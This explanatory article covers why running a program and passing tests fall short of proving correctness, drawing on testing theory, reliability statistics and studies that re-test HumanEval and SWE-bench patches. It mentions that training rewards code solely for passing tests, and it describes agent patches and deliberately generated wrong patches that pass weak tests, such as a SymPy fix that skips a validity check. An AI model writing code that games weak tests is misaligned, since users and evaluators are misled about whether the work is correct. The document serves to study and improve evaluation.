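# Running code and passing tests as incomplete evidence of program correctness

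## What it means to run a program and pass a test

People usually find out whether a program works by running it and watching what it does. Programmers do this many times a day, and so does anyone who clicks through a newly built app. If the program does what the person hoped, or passes a set of prepared tests, that is evidence that it is correct. The evidence is incomplete because it covers only the cases somebody tried, and people go on to rely on the program in others. Software researchers have studied this gap since the 1970s. It matters more now that AI models write working programs for people who cannot read them.

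### Programs, specifications and tests

A program is a set of instructions that a computer carries out to turn an input into an output. A small program's input can be a single number, but an application responds to much more than what the user types. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, lists database contents, device states and configuration settings among the things that can change a program's behavior. Two people who press the same button may therefore give the program different inputs because their stored data differ.

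A specification is a statement of what a program should do on every allowed input. It may be written down, or it may exist only in the mind of the person who wants the program. A program is correct if it meets its specification on every allowed input, not only on those that somebody has tried. Correctness depends on the specification, so the same code can be correct for one purpose and wrong for another.

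A test is one input, or a short sequence of actions, with a check on what the program then does. A test suite is a set of tests run together on a program. *Chapter 4* of SWEBOK, a standard guide to software engineering, defines testing as checking a program's behavior on a finite set of cases, selected from a usually infinite range of possible cases.

A test needs some way to decide whether each output is right, which testers call the oracle. It may be a person, a stored answer, a reference program or a rule. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a review of 83 studies, divides a test into input, program, output and oracle. Mughal and Bilal write that the oracle is the difficult part because, for most real programs, nobody knows the right answers in advance and working them out by hand takes a lot of work. The *Glossary of Software Testing Terms v3* from ASTQB, an American body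 that certifies software testers, adds that the oracle should not be the code itself. Comparing a program's output with that same program's output would never reveal a mistake.

An edge case is an unusual or boundary input that ordinary use and simple tests seldom reach, such as an empty list or a payment of zero. A false pass is a wrong program that passes every test run on it. ASTQB uses nearly the same term, "false-pass result", for a test result that misses a defect in the program.

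### A leap-year function that passes its tests

The leap-year rule is a convenient example because its specification is short and public. According to the U.S. Naval Observatory's *Leap Years* page, a year in the civil calendar is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a century year must be divisible by 400. So 2000 was a leap year, but 1900 was not and 2100 will not be. The exception exists because the cycle of the seasons takes about 365.2422 days, and a leap day every four years would make the average calendar year slightly too long, at 365.25 days. Dropping three leap days every 400 years reduces the average to 365.2425.

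Suppose someone asks for a function (a small, reusable piece of a program) that takes a year and returns "true" for a leap year and "false" for any other, but the function they get checks only whether the year is divisible by 4. In Python, its whole body would be `return year % 4 == 0`, where the percent sign gives the remainder after division. The tester tries 2023, 2024 and then, remembering that century years are somehow different, 2000.

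| Year | Answer under the rule | Answer from the function | In the test suite? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | false | false | yes, passes |
| 2024 | true | true | yes, passes |
| 2000 | true | true | yes, passes |
| 1900 | false | true | no |
| 2100 | false | true | no |

All three tests pass even though the function is wrong, so the result is a false pass. The year 2000 looks like the edge case a careful tester would choose, and it would catch a function that treated every century year as a non-leap year. This function ignores the century rules altogether and gets 2000 right by luck, because the exception for century years and the exception to that exception cancel out. Testing 1900 instead would have revealed the error.

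The function gives the wrong answer for three years in every 400, so a test on a handful of randomly chosen years will most likely miss the error. It gives the right answer for every year from 1901 to 2099, which is about the range most users will ever need.

ASTQB distinguishes a defect, which is a flaw in the program, from a failure, which is the departure from expected behavior that the flaw may cause when a run encounters it. The leap-year function always contains the defect, but it produces no failure on 2023, 2024 or 2000. On 1900 it immediately returns "true" without a warning, and this wrong answer looks the same as the correct "true" for 2024. Only somebody who already knows the answer for 1900 can tell from the output that it is wrong. Someone who can read code and knows the leap-year rule can also find the defect without running anything, because the line contains no 100 and no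 400.

Excel has a similar error, treating 1900 as a leap year. Microsoft's support article *Excel incorrectly assumes that the year 1900 is a leap year* traces the error to Lotus 1-2-3, an earlier spreadsheet program whose date system Excel adopted so that users could move worksheets between the two. By Microsoft's account, the only remaining problem is that Excel's WEEKDAY function returns wrong values for dates before March 1, 1900, which few users enter. Excel handles 2100 correctly, so its error is narrower than the one in the example. Microsoft leaves it in place because correcting it would shift almost every date in existing worksheets by a day. PC Gamer's *Today I learned that Excel incorrectly assumes 1900 was a leap year* reports no consensus on whether Lotus's programmers took a deliberate shortcut or made a mistake, and puts the number of Excel users at 750 million to a billion.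 Most of those users could work in Excel for decades without encountering the error.

Whether the divide-by-4 check is an error depends on which inputs the specification allows. The check is correct if the specification covers only the years 2001 to 2099, but wrong in a program for historical dates. Analog Devices describes the leap-year correction in its DS1307, a clock chip still in production, as valid up to 2100.

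### When the oracle is too weak

Trying more years would expose the faulty function only if the oracle were good enough. Mughal and Bilal, who also use a leap-year function as their running example, describe checks that testers fall back on when they have no stored answers. One checks that outputs meet a condition, such as every reported leap year being divisible by 4. Another runs the function twice on the same year and compares the results. The faulty function passes both checks for every year, including 1900 and 2100.

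Barr and colleagues imagine a perfect oracle, the "ground truth", which always gives the right answer. They call a real oracle sound if everything it accepts is right by that standard, and complete if it accepts everything that is right. The two fallback checks are complete but not sound, because they never reject a good answer but do accept some bad ones. Barr and colleagues add that nobody has access to the ground truth except in the most trivial cases.

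People can be weak oracles too. According to Barr and colleagues, testers in much of industry have no formal specification or automatic check and must judge the program's behavior by eye. A tester who remembers only that leap years come every four years would wrongly approve an output of "true" for 1900.

### Running, looking right and being right

When people say that a program works, they may mean that it started without an error, that its output looked plausible, or that its output matched the specification. Each of these takes a different amount of knowledge to check.

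A person can notice an error message or a crash while knowing almost nothing about the program. Barr and colleagues call a check for such signs an implicit oracle. It requires no specification or knowledge of the subject, and it applies to nearly all programs. However, *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (2026) notes that checks of this kind mainly find failures that surface while the program runs, and can miss silent semantic errors. For example, they would miss a wrong answer from the leap-year function, because it does not crash on any year.

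An output is plausible if it has the right form and falls within the range the person expected. Plausible output is a better sign than a program starting without errors, because a program can run smoothly and print nonsense. But a plausible output can still be wrong, as when a leap-year function returns "true" for 1900, which was not a leap year. To establish that an output is correct, somebody has to compare it with what the specification requires for that input, and the result applies only to that input.

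A school-trips app shows how much these observations can differ. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026) describes how one of its authors, a primary-school teacher in Romania with no programming background, had an AI tool build the app from a detailed written description. The tool took about seven minutes, and according to its summary, the app met all the specified requirements. The app ran, and Mancas and Mancas found it impressive at first glance, with polished screens in excellent Romanian and demonstration data that included real schools and believable pupil names.

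The description had asked for a list of pupils who had not paid for a trip by the day before it. The app's "Debtors" screen instead listed every pupil enrolled in a trip. A status column marked unpaid fees in red, so a user who read each row could tell who owed money, but a user who relied on the title would think that families who had paid still owed money. The teacher had written most of the description, so she could compare the app with it. She tested how the app behaved while her co-author, a computer scientist, examined the database design, and testing took more than 24 working hours in total. One app is not enough to estimate how common such faults are, but checking only that the screen opened and filled with names would not have revealed this one.

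### Who relies on these checks

Running code appeals to evaluators who lack expertise because they can see the result without understanding what produced it. Someone who cannot understand any of the trips app's code can still see whether the list appears.

Non-programmers who use AI-built applications rely most heavily on running a program to judge whether it is correct. Many of them practice vibe coding, a term coined by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. They describe the software they want to an AI and judge the result by using it, reading little or none of the code. In Karpathy's description, quoted in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), such developers "forget that the code even exists". *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) summarizes earlier studies in which users without formal training tended to assume that code was correct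 if it ran. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), a review of 101 blogs, forum threads and similar practitioner sources, found that some people skipped tests or delegated them to the AI. When the AI handles the tests too, it is possible that no human has looked at either the code or the tests.

Professional developers could read the suggested code they accept, but they often run it instead. Fawzy and colleagues cite research in which developers treated successful execution as sufficient validation. But the experienced developers observed in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* avoided pure vibe coding.

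Researchers who build benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems for comparing AI models, use tests because checking thousands of answers by hand is impractical. A computer runs each answer against a test suite and counts the passes. HumanEval, a well-known set of 164 small programming problems, has fewer than ten tests per problem on average, and at least one problem has only a single test. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) found an incorrect answer that passed HumanEval's tests. The problem asks for the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's function sorted the common elements and then converted them to a set, which does not preserve order. On HumanEval's test inputs, the numbers happened to come out sorted anyway, so the function passed. When both lists were 6, 8, 1, it returned the numbers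 in the wrong order.

A failed test can also be misleading. Liu and colleagues write that some benchmark problems are described so vaguely that a capable model may interpret them differently from whoever wrote the tests, and fail for that reason.

Developers of AI models also use tests in training, rewarding a model when its code passes. The reward depends only on the tests. If those tests covered just 2023, 2024 and 2000, a model that wrote the divide-by-4 function would get the same reward as one that implemented the full rule.

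## What testing theory says a passing test can prove

A single wrong answer proves that a program is incorrect, while a right answer shows only that it works for that input. If a leap-year function returns "true" for 1900, which was not a leap year, the function is wrong no matter how many other years it gets right. If it returns "true" for 2024, the tester learns only that it handles 2024 correctly.

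Both conclusions depend on the oracle. In Barr and colleagues' terms, a tester can trust a failure if the oracle is complete and can trust a pass if it is sound.

*Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997), a survey of testing research, opens with the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's well-known 1972 statement that testing can "show the presence of bugs, but never their absence". According to the newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, Dijkstra acknowledged in the same text that a tester can prove a function correct by trying all its inputs, if their number is finite.

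### Trying every input

Exhaustive testing can prove a program correct when the possible inputs are few. If the specification of a leap-year function covers only the years 2001 to 2099, then 99 tests with a sound oracle prove it correct, provided that its output depends only on the year. If the function also reads a setting or the computer's clock, the tests cover only the conditions in which they ran.

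Testing every possible input quickly becomes impractical. A computer that runs a million tests a second could try every 32-bit whole number, about 4.3 billion values, in 72 minutes. For a function that takes two such numbers, it would need about 585,000 years. *Tutorial on Impossibility* (2007), a set of teaching notes, adds that nobody can test every path through a program, or every failure caused by a badly designed interface or incomplete requirements. Exhaustive testing of the school-trips app would have to include every possible set of stored pupils, trips and payments.

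### Why no general recipe finds the right tests

A few well-chosen tests can sometimes make all the others unnecessary, as 1900 does for the divide-by-4 function. In the 1970s, researchers asked whether they could find such tests systematically.

John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart gave a hopeful answer in *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975). They proved that properly structured tests can demonstrate the absence of errors. Their theorem is about test criteria, which are rules for what counts as a thorough set of tests. As Zhu and colleagues explain it, a criterion must have two properties:

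- It is reliable if all the test sets that meet it agree, so that if the program passes one of them, it passes them all.
- It is valid if, for every error in the program, at least one test set that meets the criterion reveals the error.

If a program passes one test set that meets a reliable and valid criterion, it passes every other such set, because the criterion is reliable. If the program contained an error, it would fail at least one of these sets, because the criterion is valid. So the program has no errors.

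To choose a criterion that is both reliable and valid, a tester would have to know what error the program contains. For the divide-by-4 function, the rule "include at least one century year" is not reliable, because a set containing 2000 can pass while a set containing 1900 fails. The rule "use only years from 1901 to 2099" is reliable, since every set passes, but it is not valid, since no set reveals the error. The rule "include 1900" is both reliable and valid for this function, but it is not reliable for a function that treats every century year as a non-leap year. That function passes a test on 1900 alone and fails if the tester adds 2000.

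Zhu and colleagues report a related objection that Elaine Weyuker and Thomas Ostrand made in 1980. For any given program, every criterion is either reliable or valid. If the program passes every test set that meets the criterion, the criterion is reliable by default.

Howden (1976), in *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy*, called a set of tests reliable if it reveals an error whenever the program has one. Every program has such a set, because a single failing input is enough for an incorrect program and any set is enough for a correct one. But Howden proved that no algorithm can produce a reliable set for every program.

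The leap-year function can illustrate why. Suppose its specification covers every future year, and a programmer alters a correct version. For year *n*, the altered function also runs some other program for *n* steps, and it returns the wrong answer if that program has stopped by then. The altered function is correct only if the other program never stops. Anyone with a procedure for finding reliable tests could apply it to the altered function, run the tests, and learn whether the other program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide this for all programs, so the procedure for finding reliable tests cannot exist.

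Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, is broader. It concerns properties of what a program computes, such as "gives the right answer for every year". No procedure can decide for every program whether it has such a property, unless all programs have it or none do. The theorem applies to automatic code analysis as well as testing.

These results rule out a universal method, but people can still prove particular programs correct or find methods for restricted classes of programs. In *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, Chow accepts that the general problem has no solution and considers only control structures that can be modeled as a fixed set of states with rules for moving between them. According to Zhu and colleagues, most researchers turned to practical approximations. These include code coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests execute,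 and mutation testing, which measures how many deliberately planted errors the tests catch.

### What a run of passes says about the failure rate

A tester who cannot prove that a program is correct can still estimate how often it fails. Suppose the program fails on a fraction *p* of inputs, and the tester picks *n* inputs independently at random. Each test passes with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*.

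The divide-by-4 function fails for three years in every 400, so *p* is 0.0075. Tests of ten random years all pass about 93% of the time, and tests of 100 random years all pass about 47% of the time. The tester needs about 400 random years for a 95% chance of finding the error. Someone who knows the century rule can find it with a single test, the year 1900.

In practice the tester knows the number of passes and wants to know *p*. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997), written for the European Space Agency, gives a formula for an upper limit on *p* after *n* tests without a failure. For 95% confidence, the tester sets (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solves for *p*. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the answer is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 passes, the upper limit is about 1%, because a program with a failure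 rate above 1% would pass 300 random tests less than 5% of the time.

Another approach is Bayesian, which means starting with a belief about *p* and updating it as results come in. Miller, Morell and colleagues (1992), in *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures*, developed formulas that combine random test results with prior assumptions about the program and information on its inputs. In the simplest case, the tester starts by treating every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *n* passes, the plausibility of each value is proportional to (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the average over all values is:

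∫ *p*(1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* ÷ ∫ (1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* = 1/(*n* + 2)

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. The estimated failure rate is 1/2 before any tests, 1/5 after three passes and just under 1% after 100, and it never reaches zero. A tester with good reasons to expect a reliable program could start from a more favorable belief and get a lower estimate, but part of the confidence would then come from those reasons and not from the tests.

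Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe how engineers used this kind of calculation for software that was meant to shut down a nuclear reactor safely. The system's design allowed at most one failure per 1,000 demands, a fairly modest target because the reactor had a simpler backup system without software. For 99% confidence in that figure, the system had to handle 4,603 simulated demands in a row without failing.

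Littlewood and Wright also worked out how much more testing a system needs after a failure. Repeating the same test after fixing the fault is not enough, because an early failure suggests that the software may be poor. Under their rule, if the system fails on the 1,000th demand, then after the repair it must handle another 5,635 without failing. They point out that even software whose faults are never fixed will pass a fixed-length test if people repeat it often enough.

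### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

The number of tests needed grows in proportion to the reliability one wants to demonstrate. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that an observer who knows only that a program has run for some time without failing should give it a 50:50 chance of running that long again without failing. For example, someone who knows only that a new app has worked for an hour should give it even odds of working for a second hour.

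That may be acceptable for most software, but Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement for civil aircraft of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But an observer with no prior knowledge would need to see a billion hours of failure-free operation for the next billion to have just a 50% chance of being failure-free.

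Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar conclusion at NASA. They calculated how long testers would expect to wait for the first failure of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. The expected wait is over 1.1 million years with one copy of the system running, and still 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

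Fixing faults found during testing does not help enough, because the returns diminish. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a command and control system, testers needed 6,380 seconds of running time to reach an estimated average of 289 seconds between failures, a ratio of about 22 to 1. To reach 1,054 seconds, they needed 74,364 seconds, a ratio of about 70 to 1. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, leaving those that cause failures less often. In one set of data on large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

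There are exceptions. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives only one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could demonstrate the same one-in-a-billion reliability in about 1.3 years. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though doing so is probably not practical in all cases.

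Modest amounts of random testing are also useful because they are good at ruling out frequent failures, which users would meet first. Strigini and Littlewood recall a timing bug that delayed the first Space Shuttle launch and had more than a 1 in 100 chance of causing a failure on any mission. A few hundred realistic tests would probably have exposed it.

### When the formulas do not apply

All these calculations rest on assumptions about how the tester picks inputs, how the program behaves and how good the oracle is, and everyday testing often violates those assumptions.

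**Inputs match real use.** The same program can have very different failure rates for different people. The divide-by-4 function fails on 0.75% of years picked evenly from a 400-year cycle. It never fails for a school that enters only pupils' birth years, but a genealogist working with records from 1900 would see the error constantly. Strigini and Littlewood warn that developers of new software often misjudge how people will use it, and that adding a feature can change how often people use the old ones. They doubt that spreadsheets and word processors have an "average" user. If the test inputs differ enough from real ones, the estimate could in theory be wrong by any amount. Attackers are an extreme case because they look for inputs that make the program fail.

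The 3/*n* formula assumes random tests, but most test suites consist of a few cases that a programmer thought important, so applying the formula to them produces a meaningless figure. Hand-picked tests can be much better than random ones, as with 1900, or much worse, as with 2023, 2024 and 2000.

**Tests are assumed to be independent.** Running the leap-year function on 2024 a hundred times provides no more evidence than running it once, and tests that differ only slightly provide less evidence than their number suggests. Littlewood and Wright call independence an idealization even for the reactor, but a reasonable one, because emergencies there are far apart and the system probably retains nothing from one to the next. The assumption is less reasonable for an app that stores data, because each action changes the conditions for the next.

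**The calculation assumes that behavior is repeatable**, because it uses a single, constant value of *p*. Butler and Finelli point out that a design flaw can corrupt a program's internal state without immediately causing a wrong output, and that the corrupted state may spoil later outputs. A short test from a fresh start would miss this. Some programs also run several operations at once, and their results can depend on which operation finishes first. If a fault of this kind appears once in 10,000 runs, a test will almost always pass. Changes to the program are also a problem, and Strigini and Littlewood note that assessors in some nuclear applications treat any modified program as a new one and restart the count from zero.

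The rule of three assumes that the oracle notices every failure. Strigini and Littlewood correct for oracles that miss some. If the oracle notices only a fraction *O* of failures, a program with failure rate *p* appears to fail at a rate of *O* × *p*, and the rule of three becomes 3/(*O* × *n*). A tester who overlooks half of all wrong outputs therefore needs 600 passes to reach the conclusion that 300 would otherwise support. A tester who believes that every fourth year is a leap year will notice none of the divide-by-4 function's failures, so *O* is zero and no number of passes is evidence against the error.

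### The oracle problem

The oracle problem is the difficulty of telling right outputs from wrong ones. In 1982 Weyuker called programs "non-testable" if they had no oracle, or none that a tester could use in practice.

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. If a program splits a large number into two factors, anyone can multiply them to see whether the result is right. But if a program is meant to find the shortest route through 1,000 towns, a tester can confirm that its route visits every town and add up the length, but cannot easily tell whether a shorter one exists. The program could return a mediocre route every time and still pass these checks.

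According to Barr and colleagues, researchers have made much more progress on generating test inputs automatically than on checking the outputs. A computer can produce a million inputs overnight, but without an automatic oracle to check the results, a person has to judge all million of them. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* treats oracles as decision aids that are useful but sometimes lead to the wrong decision.

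One possible solution is to write a second program for the same task and compare the two programs' outputs. This helps, but less than it seems to, because it can't catch mistakes that both programs make. In an experiment described by Butler and Finelli, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that this happens because some inputs are harder than others, so where one programmer goes wrong, another is more likely to go wrong too. For example, two people who write leap-year functions separately may both forget the century rule, and then both programs will wrongly treat 1900 as a leap year.

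A test can also miss a fault because it doesn't check what the fault affects. Barr and colleagues say a tester can observe database contents, running time and power consumption, among other things. Most tests check only a few of these. If a function returned the right answer for every leap year but also deleted a file each time, it would pass any test that checked only the answer.

### What running a program can settle

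Whether a run can answer a question depends on whether the question is about that run or about everything the program might do.

| Question | Can running the program answer it? | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Is this output right for this input? | Yes | The tester needs a sound oracle. |
| How long did this run take? | Yes | Other data or another computer may give a different time. |
| Did the program crash on this run? | Yes | A run without a crash can still produce a wrong answer. |
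| Is the program right on every allowed input? | Only if the tester can try them all | Passes on some inputs do not prove anything about the rest. |
| Is it free of rare timing faults? | No | The same test can pass thousands of times before the operations happen in the harmful order. |
| Does it have hidden side effects? | Only those that the tester looks for | A check on the output does not cover files, stored data or network traffic. |
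| Is it free of vulnerabilities? | No | An attacker needs only one harmful input that nobody tried. |
| Does it do what its owner wanted but never stated? | Only in the cases the owner sees | Nobody else can write a test for a wish they do not know about. |

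## Benchmarks re-tested with more and harder tests

Researchers measure how common false passes are by running extra tests on programs that passed a benchmark's tests and counting how many fail. If the new tests are fair, each program that fails them was a false pass. AI benchmarks suit these studies because they come with thousands of stored programs from different models. Most also have a reference solution, a program or patch that the benchmark's builders treat as correct.

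Many benchmarks report a score called pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* programs written by a model for the same problem passes all the tests. To estimate it, researchers have the model write *n* programs, count the number *c* that pass, and calculate how likely a random choice of *k* programs is to include at least one of those:

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, and the benchmark score is the average over all problems. If 50 of 200 programs pass, pass@1 is 25% and pass@10 is about 95%. A program counts as correct if it passes the benchmark's tests, so incorrect programs that pass inflate the score.

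### HumanEval with 80 times as many tests

In an early study of this kind, Liu and colleagues (2023) built a system called EvalPlus and used it to extend HumanEval, a set of 164 small Python problems, into a stricter version called HumanEval+. The models they graded are long outdated, but later researchers built on the method.

EvalPlus first gives ChatGPT the reference solution, a few existing test inputs and an instruction to write difficult new ones. This produces about 30 seed inputs per problem. Generating thousands this way would have been slow and expensive, so EvalPlus makes the rest by changing the seeds in ways that suit their data type. It raises or lowers a number by 1, removes or repeats an item in a list, or replaces part of a piece of text. It adds each valid result to the pool of inputs that it can change again.

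The divide-by-4 leap-year function shows why good seeds matter. Starting from 2024, EvalPlus would need 76 increments of 1 to reach 2100, where the function fails. A model given the reference solution, which contains the numbers 100 and 400, might generate 2100 as a seed.

Some of the changed inputs fall outside what a problem allows. A function meant only for positive numbers, for example, should not fail a test because of what it does with −3. Liu and colleagues therefore wrote input contracts for 83 of the problems. A contract is a condition that every input must meet, such as *n* > 0, and EvalPlus discards inputs that violate it.

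EvalPlus uses the reference solution as its oracle. It runs the reference solution and the model's program on the same input and compares the outputs, a method called differential testing. Nobody has to work out the right answers by hand, so it is practical to have hundreds of tests per problem.

EvalPlus used differential testing, which compares a program's outputs with those of a reference solution, to find an error in a ChatGPT function that had passed HumanEval's tests. The function should return the sorted common elements of two lists, but when both lists are [6, 8, 1], it returns 8, 1, 6 instead of 1, 6, 8. It sorts the numbers but then puts them in a set, and the usual version of Python arranges small whole numbers in a small set by their remainder after division by 8. The 8 has a remainder of 0, so it comes out first. The common elements in one of HumanEval's own tests, 2 and 3, stay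 in order, so that test didn't reveal the error. A tester using differential testing can find the error without knowing its cause by trying an input for which the two programs give different outputs.

EvalPlus raised the average number of tests per problem from 9.6 to 764.1. When Liu and colleagues re-graded programs from 26 models, nearly all the scores fell. The largest drops, relative to the original scores, were 19.3% for pass@1, 24.9% for pass@10 and 28.9% for pass@100. GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, wrote one program per problem, and its score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%. That means 20 of the 145 programs that passed the original tests, or about 14%, failed the new ones.

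The new tests also changed how the models ranked. On the original tests, ChatGPT and WizardCoder-CodeLlama tied at 73.2%, ahead of Phind-CodeLlama at 71.3%. On HumanEval+, Phind-CodeLlama scored 67.1%, WizardCoder-CodeLlama 64.6% and ChatGPT 63.4%. So false passes can distort comparisons between models as well as individual scores.

Differential testing depends on the reference solution being right. Liu and colleagues wrote their own solutions to all 164 HumanEval problems, compared them with the originals, and found defects in 18 of the originals, about 11%. Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled edge cases such as an empty list, and three were too slow. One faulty solution, a function for checking dates, was meant to reject day 31 only in 30-day months, but a missing pair of brackets made it reject the 31st of every month, including 12-31-1999. None of HumanEval's tests revealed the mistake.

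Most of the added tests turned out to be unnecessary. Liu and colleagues tried several ways of choosing a small selection, with these results for GPT-4:

| Tests used | Average tests per problem | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original HumanEval | 9.6 | 88.4% |
| Selected to run the same branches of code as the full set | 11.3 | 86.0% |
| Selected to catch the same planted errors | 11.4 | 82.9% |
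| Selected to catch the same wrong programs by other models | 13.8 | 78.7% |
| Selected by all three rules together | 16.1 | 78.0% |
| Full HumanEval+ | 764.1 | 76.2% |

Tests selected for code coverage caught few of GPT-4's false passes, while tests selected to catch other models' wrong programs caught most of them. This suggests that different models tend to fail on the same inputs.

### Patches to real projects

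Each HumanEval problem requires only a short function. SWE-bench, released in 2023, has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, a coding agent (an AI model that writes, runs and revises code over many steps on its own) receives a project's code and an issue, a written bug report or feature request. The agent writes a patch, and the benchmark runs hidden tests on it. Some tests check that the patch resolves the issue, and others check that existing features still work.

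Each SWE-bench task takes its tests and its reference patch from the change that the project's developers made to resolve the issue. The developers wrote the tests to check their own patch, not to distinguish every correct patch from every incorrect one. SWE-bench Lite is a subset of 300 tasks, and SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 that OpenAI selected in 2024 after 93 developers screened a larger set for unclear descriptions and unfair tests.

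Reading the patches is the most direct way to look for false passes. In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) compared 251 passing patches from one agent with the developers' own. They judged 32 (12.75%) to be incorrect. Another 37 (14.74%) were incomplete, for example because they left out an edge case, and 9 (3.59%) changed different files or functions from the developers' patch. They attributed all 78 (31.08%) to weak tests, though some of the 9 may be correct, since developers can often fix a bug in more than one place. In another 82 cases, the issue or its comments already contained the solution, which makes the benchmark easier but doesn't make the patch wrong.

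Running existing tests takes less work than writing new ones. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, noticed that SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed when they resolved the issue. They ran all of each project's test files on 877 passing patches from three agents on SWE-bench Verified. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed because they had broken something else in the project.

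Wang and colleagues then had an AI model write tests on which an agent's patch and the reference patch would behave differently. The model produced such tests for 29.6% of the patches. A difference is not necessarily an error, so they examined 77 of these patches by hand. They found 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51, even with the issue, the code and the test results. From this sample they estimated that about 11% of passing patches were incorrect.

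One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library. With one setting switched off, SymPy failed to create ordinary points and wrongly reported an error about imaginary coordinates. The agent's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever the setting was off. This removed the false error, and the tests passed, but SymPy then also accepted coordinates that really were imaginary.

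### Writing new tests for old patches

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) automated more of the work by using an AI model to choose where to add tests in a project's code and to write them. The researchers ran these tests on the agents' patches and the reference patch, and two researchers reviewed any differences in the results. They found 176 patches on SWE-bench Lite and 169 on SWE-bench Verified that had wrongly been marked as passing.

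In one task, a function that fits a curve to data had to handle missing values. The original test removed values from both the *x* and *y* data. The new test removed them only from *x*, and one agent's patch stopped with an error because the two lists no longer had the same length.

The totals of 176 and 169 also reflect a fault in SWE-bench itself. Its parser, which reads test results from a text log, misread entries that ran over more than one line. As a result, the benchmark could pass a wrong patch even when it already had a test that the patch failed. On Lite, the new tests caught 170 of the 176 patches. On Verified, they caught 92 of the 169, and the researchers found the other 77 only after repairing the parser.

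Boxi Yu, the first author of *UTBoost*, also led a more aggressive attempt. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, published in March 2026, looked for ways to get wrong patches past the tests and then wrote new tests to stop them. Their system has two stages:

1. An AI model writes tests based on the issue, the reference patch and the existing tests. The system loosens any that depend on incidental details of the reference patch, such as the exact wording of an error message. It then works out which lines of code the patch affects and adds tests for lines that no test has run.
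2. A model writes deliberately wrong patches that still pass the original tests. Three models vote on whether each patch is relevant to the issue and whether it really behaves differently from the reference patch. The system adds tests to catch the wrong patches that get through, and it loosens any test that rejects a patch equivalent to the reference.

Strengthened tests rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, collected from the 30 highest-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified. The leading agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, and the agent dropped to fifth place.

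The deliberately wrong patches helped more than the search for lines that no test had run. The first batch of AI-written tests exposed a false pass in 190 of the 500 tasks. Tests for unrun lines raised this to 198, and the second stage, which used the wrong patches, raised it to 251. As with HumanEval+, running a line of code helped little unless a test also checked what the line did.

The researchers read 100 of the rejected patches and found faulty logic in 47. Another 35 handled the main case but missed edge cases. Most of the rest had smaller errors, such as using the wrong data type.

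Some of these verdicts depend on what the specification covers. In the researchers' main example, 25 patches to Django, a framework for building websites, failed a new test because they did not convert a database password to text. They worked with passwords stored as text but not with passwords stored as numbers. The researchers call these patches wrong because the reference patch makes the conversion, but their summary of the issue does not mention passwords stored as numbers.

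### Why the estimates differ

| Who checked | Patches | What counted against a patch | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleithan and colleagues | 251 from one agent | Judged incorrect by reading | 12.75% |
| Aleithan and colleagues | The same 251 | Judged incorrect, incomplete or in the wrong place | 31.08% |
| Wang and colleagues | 877 from three agents | Failed the developers' other tests | 7.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | The same 877 | Estimated to be incorrect, from a sample | About 11% |
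| SWE-ABS team, with UTBoost's tests | 11,041 from 30 agents | Failed an added test | 0.95% |
| SWE-ABS team, with its own tests | The same 11,041 | Failed an added test | 19.78% |

Much of the variation in rejection counts comes from the strength of the added tests. On the same 11,041 patches, UTBoost's tests rejected 105 and SWE-ABS's tests rejected 2,184. A low count may therefore mean only that the added tests were weak.

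The share of patches found to be wrong also depends on how "wrong" is defined, as the two figures from Aleithan and colleagues show, and on which agents are studied. Aleithan and colleagues studied an agent that solved about 12% of the tasks in the full benchmark, while the leading agents in the SWE-ABS study solved over 75% of those in Verified. Newer agents may make different mistakes, and they also solve harder tasks, where a wrong patch may be harder to detect.

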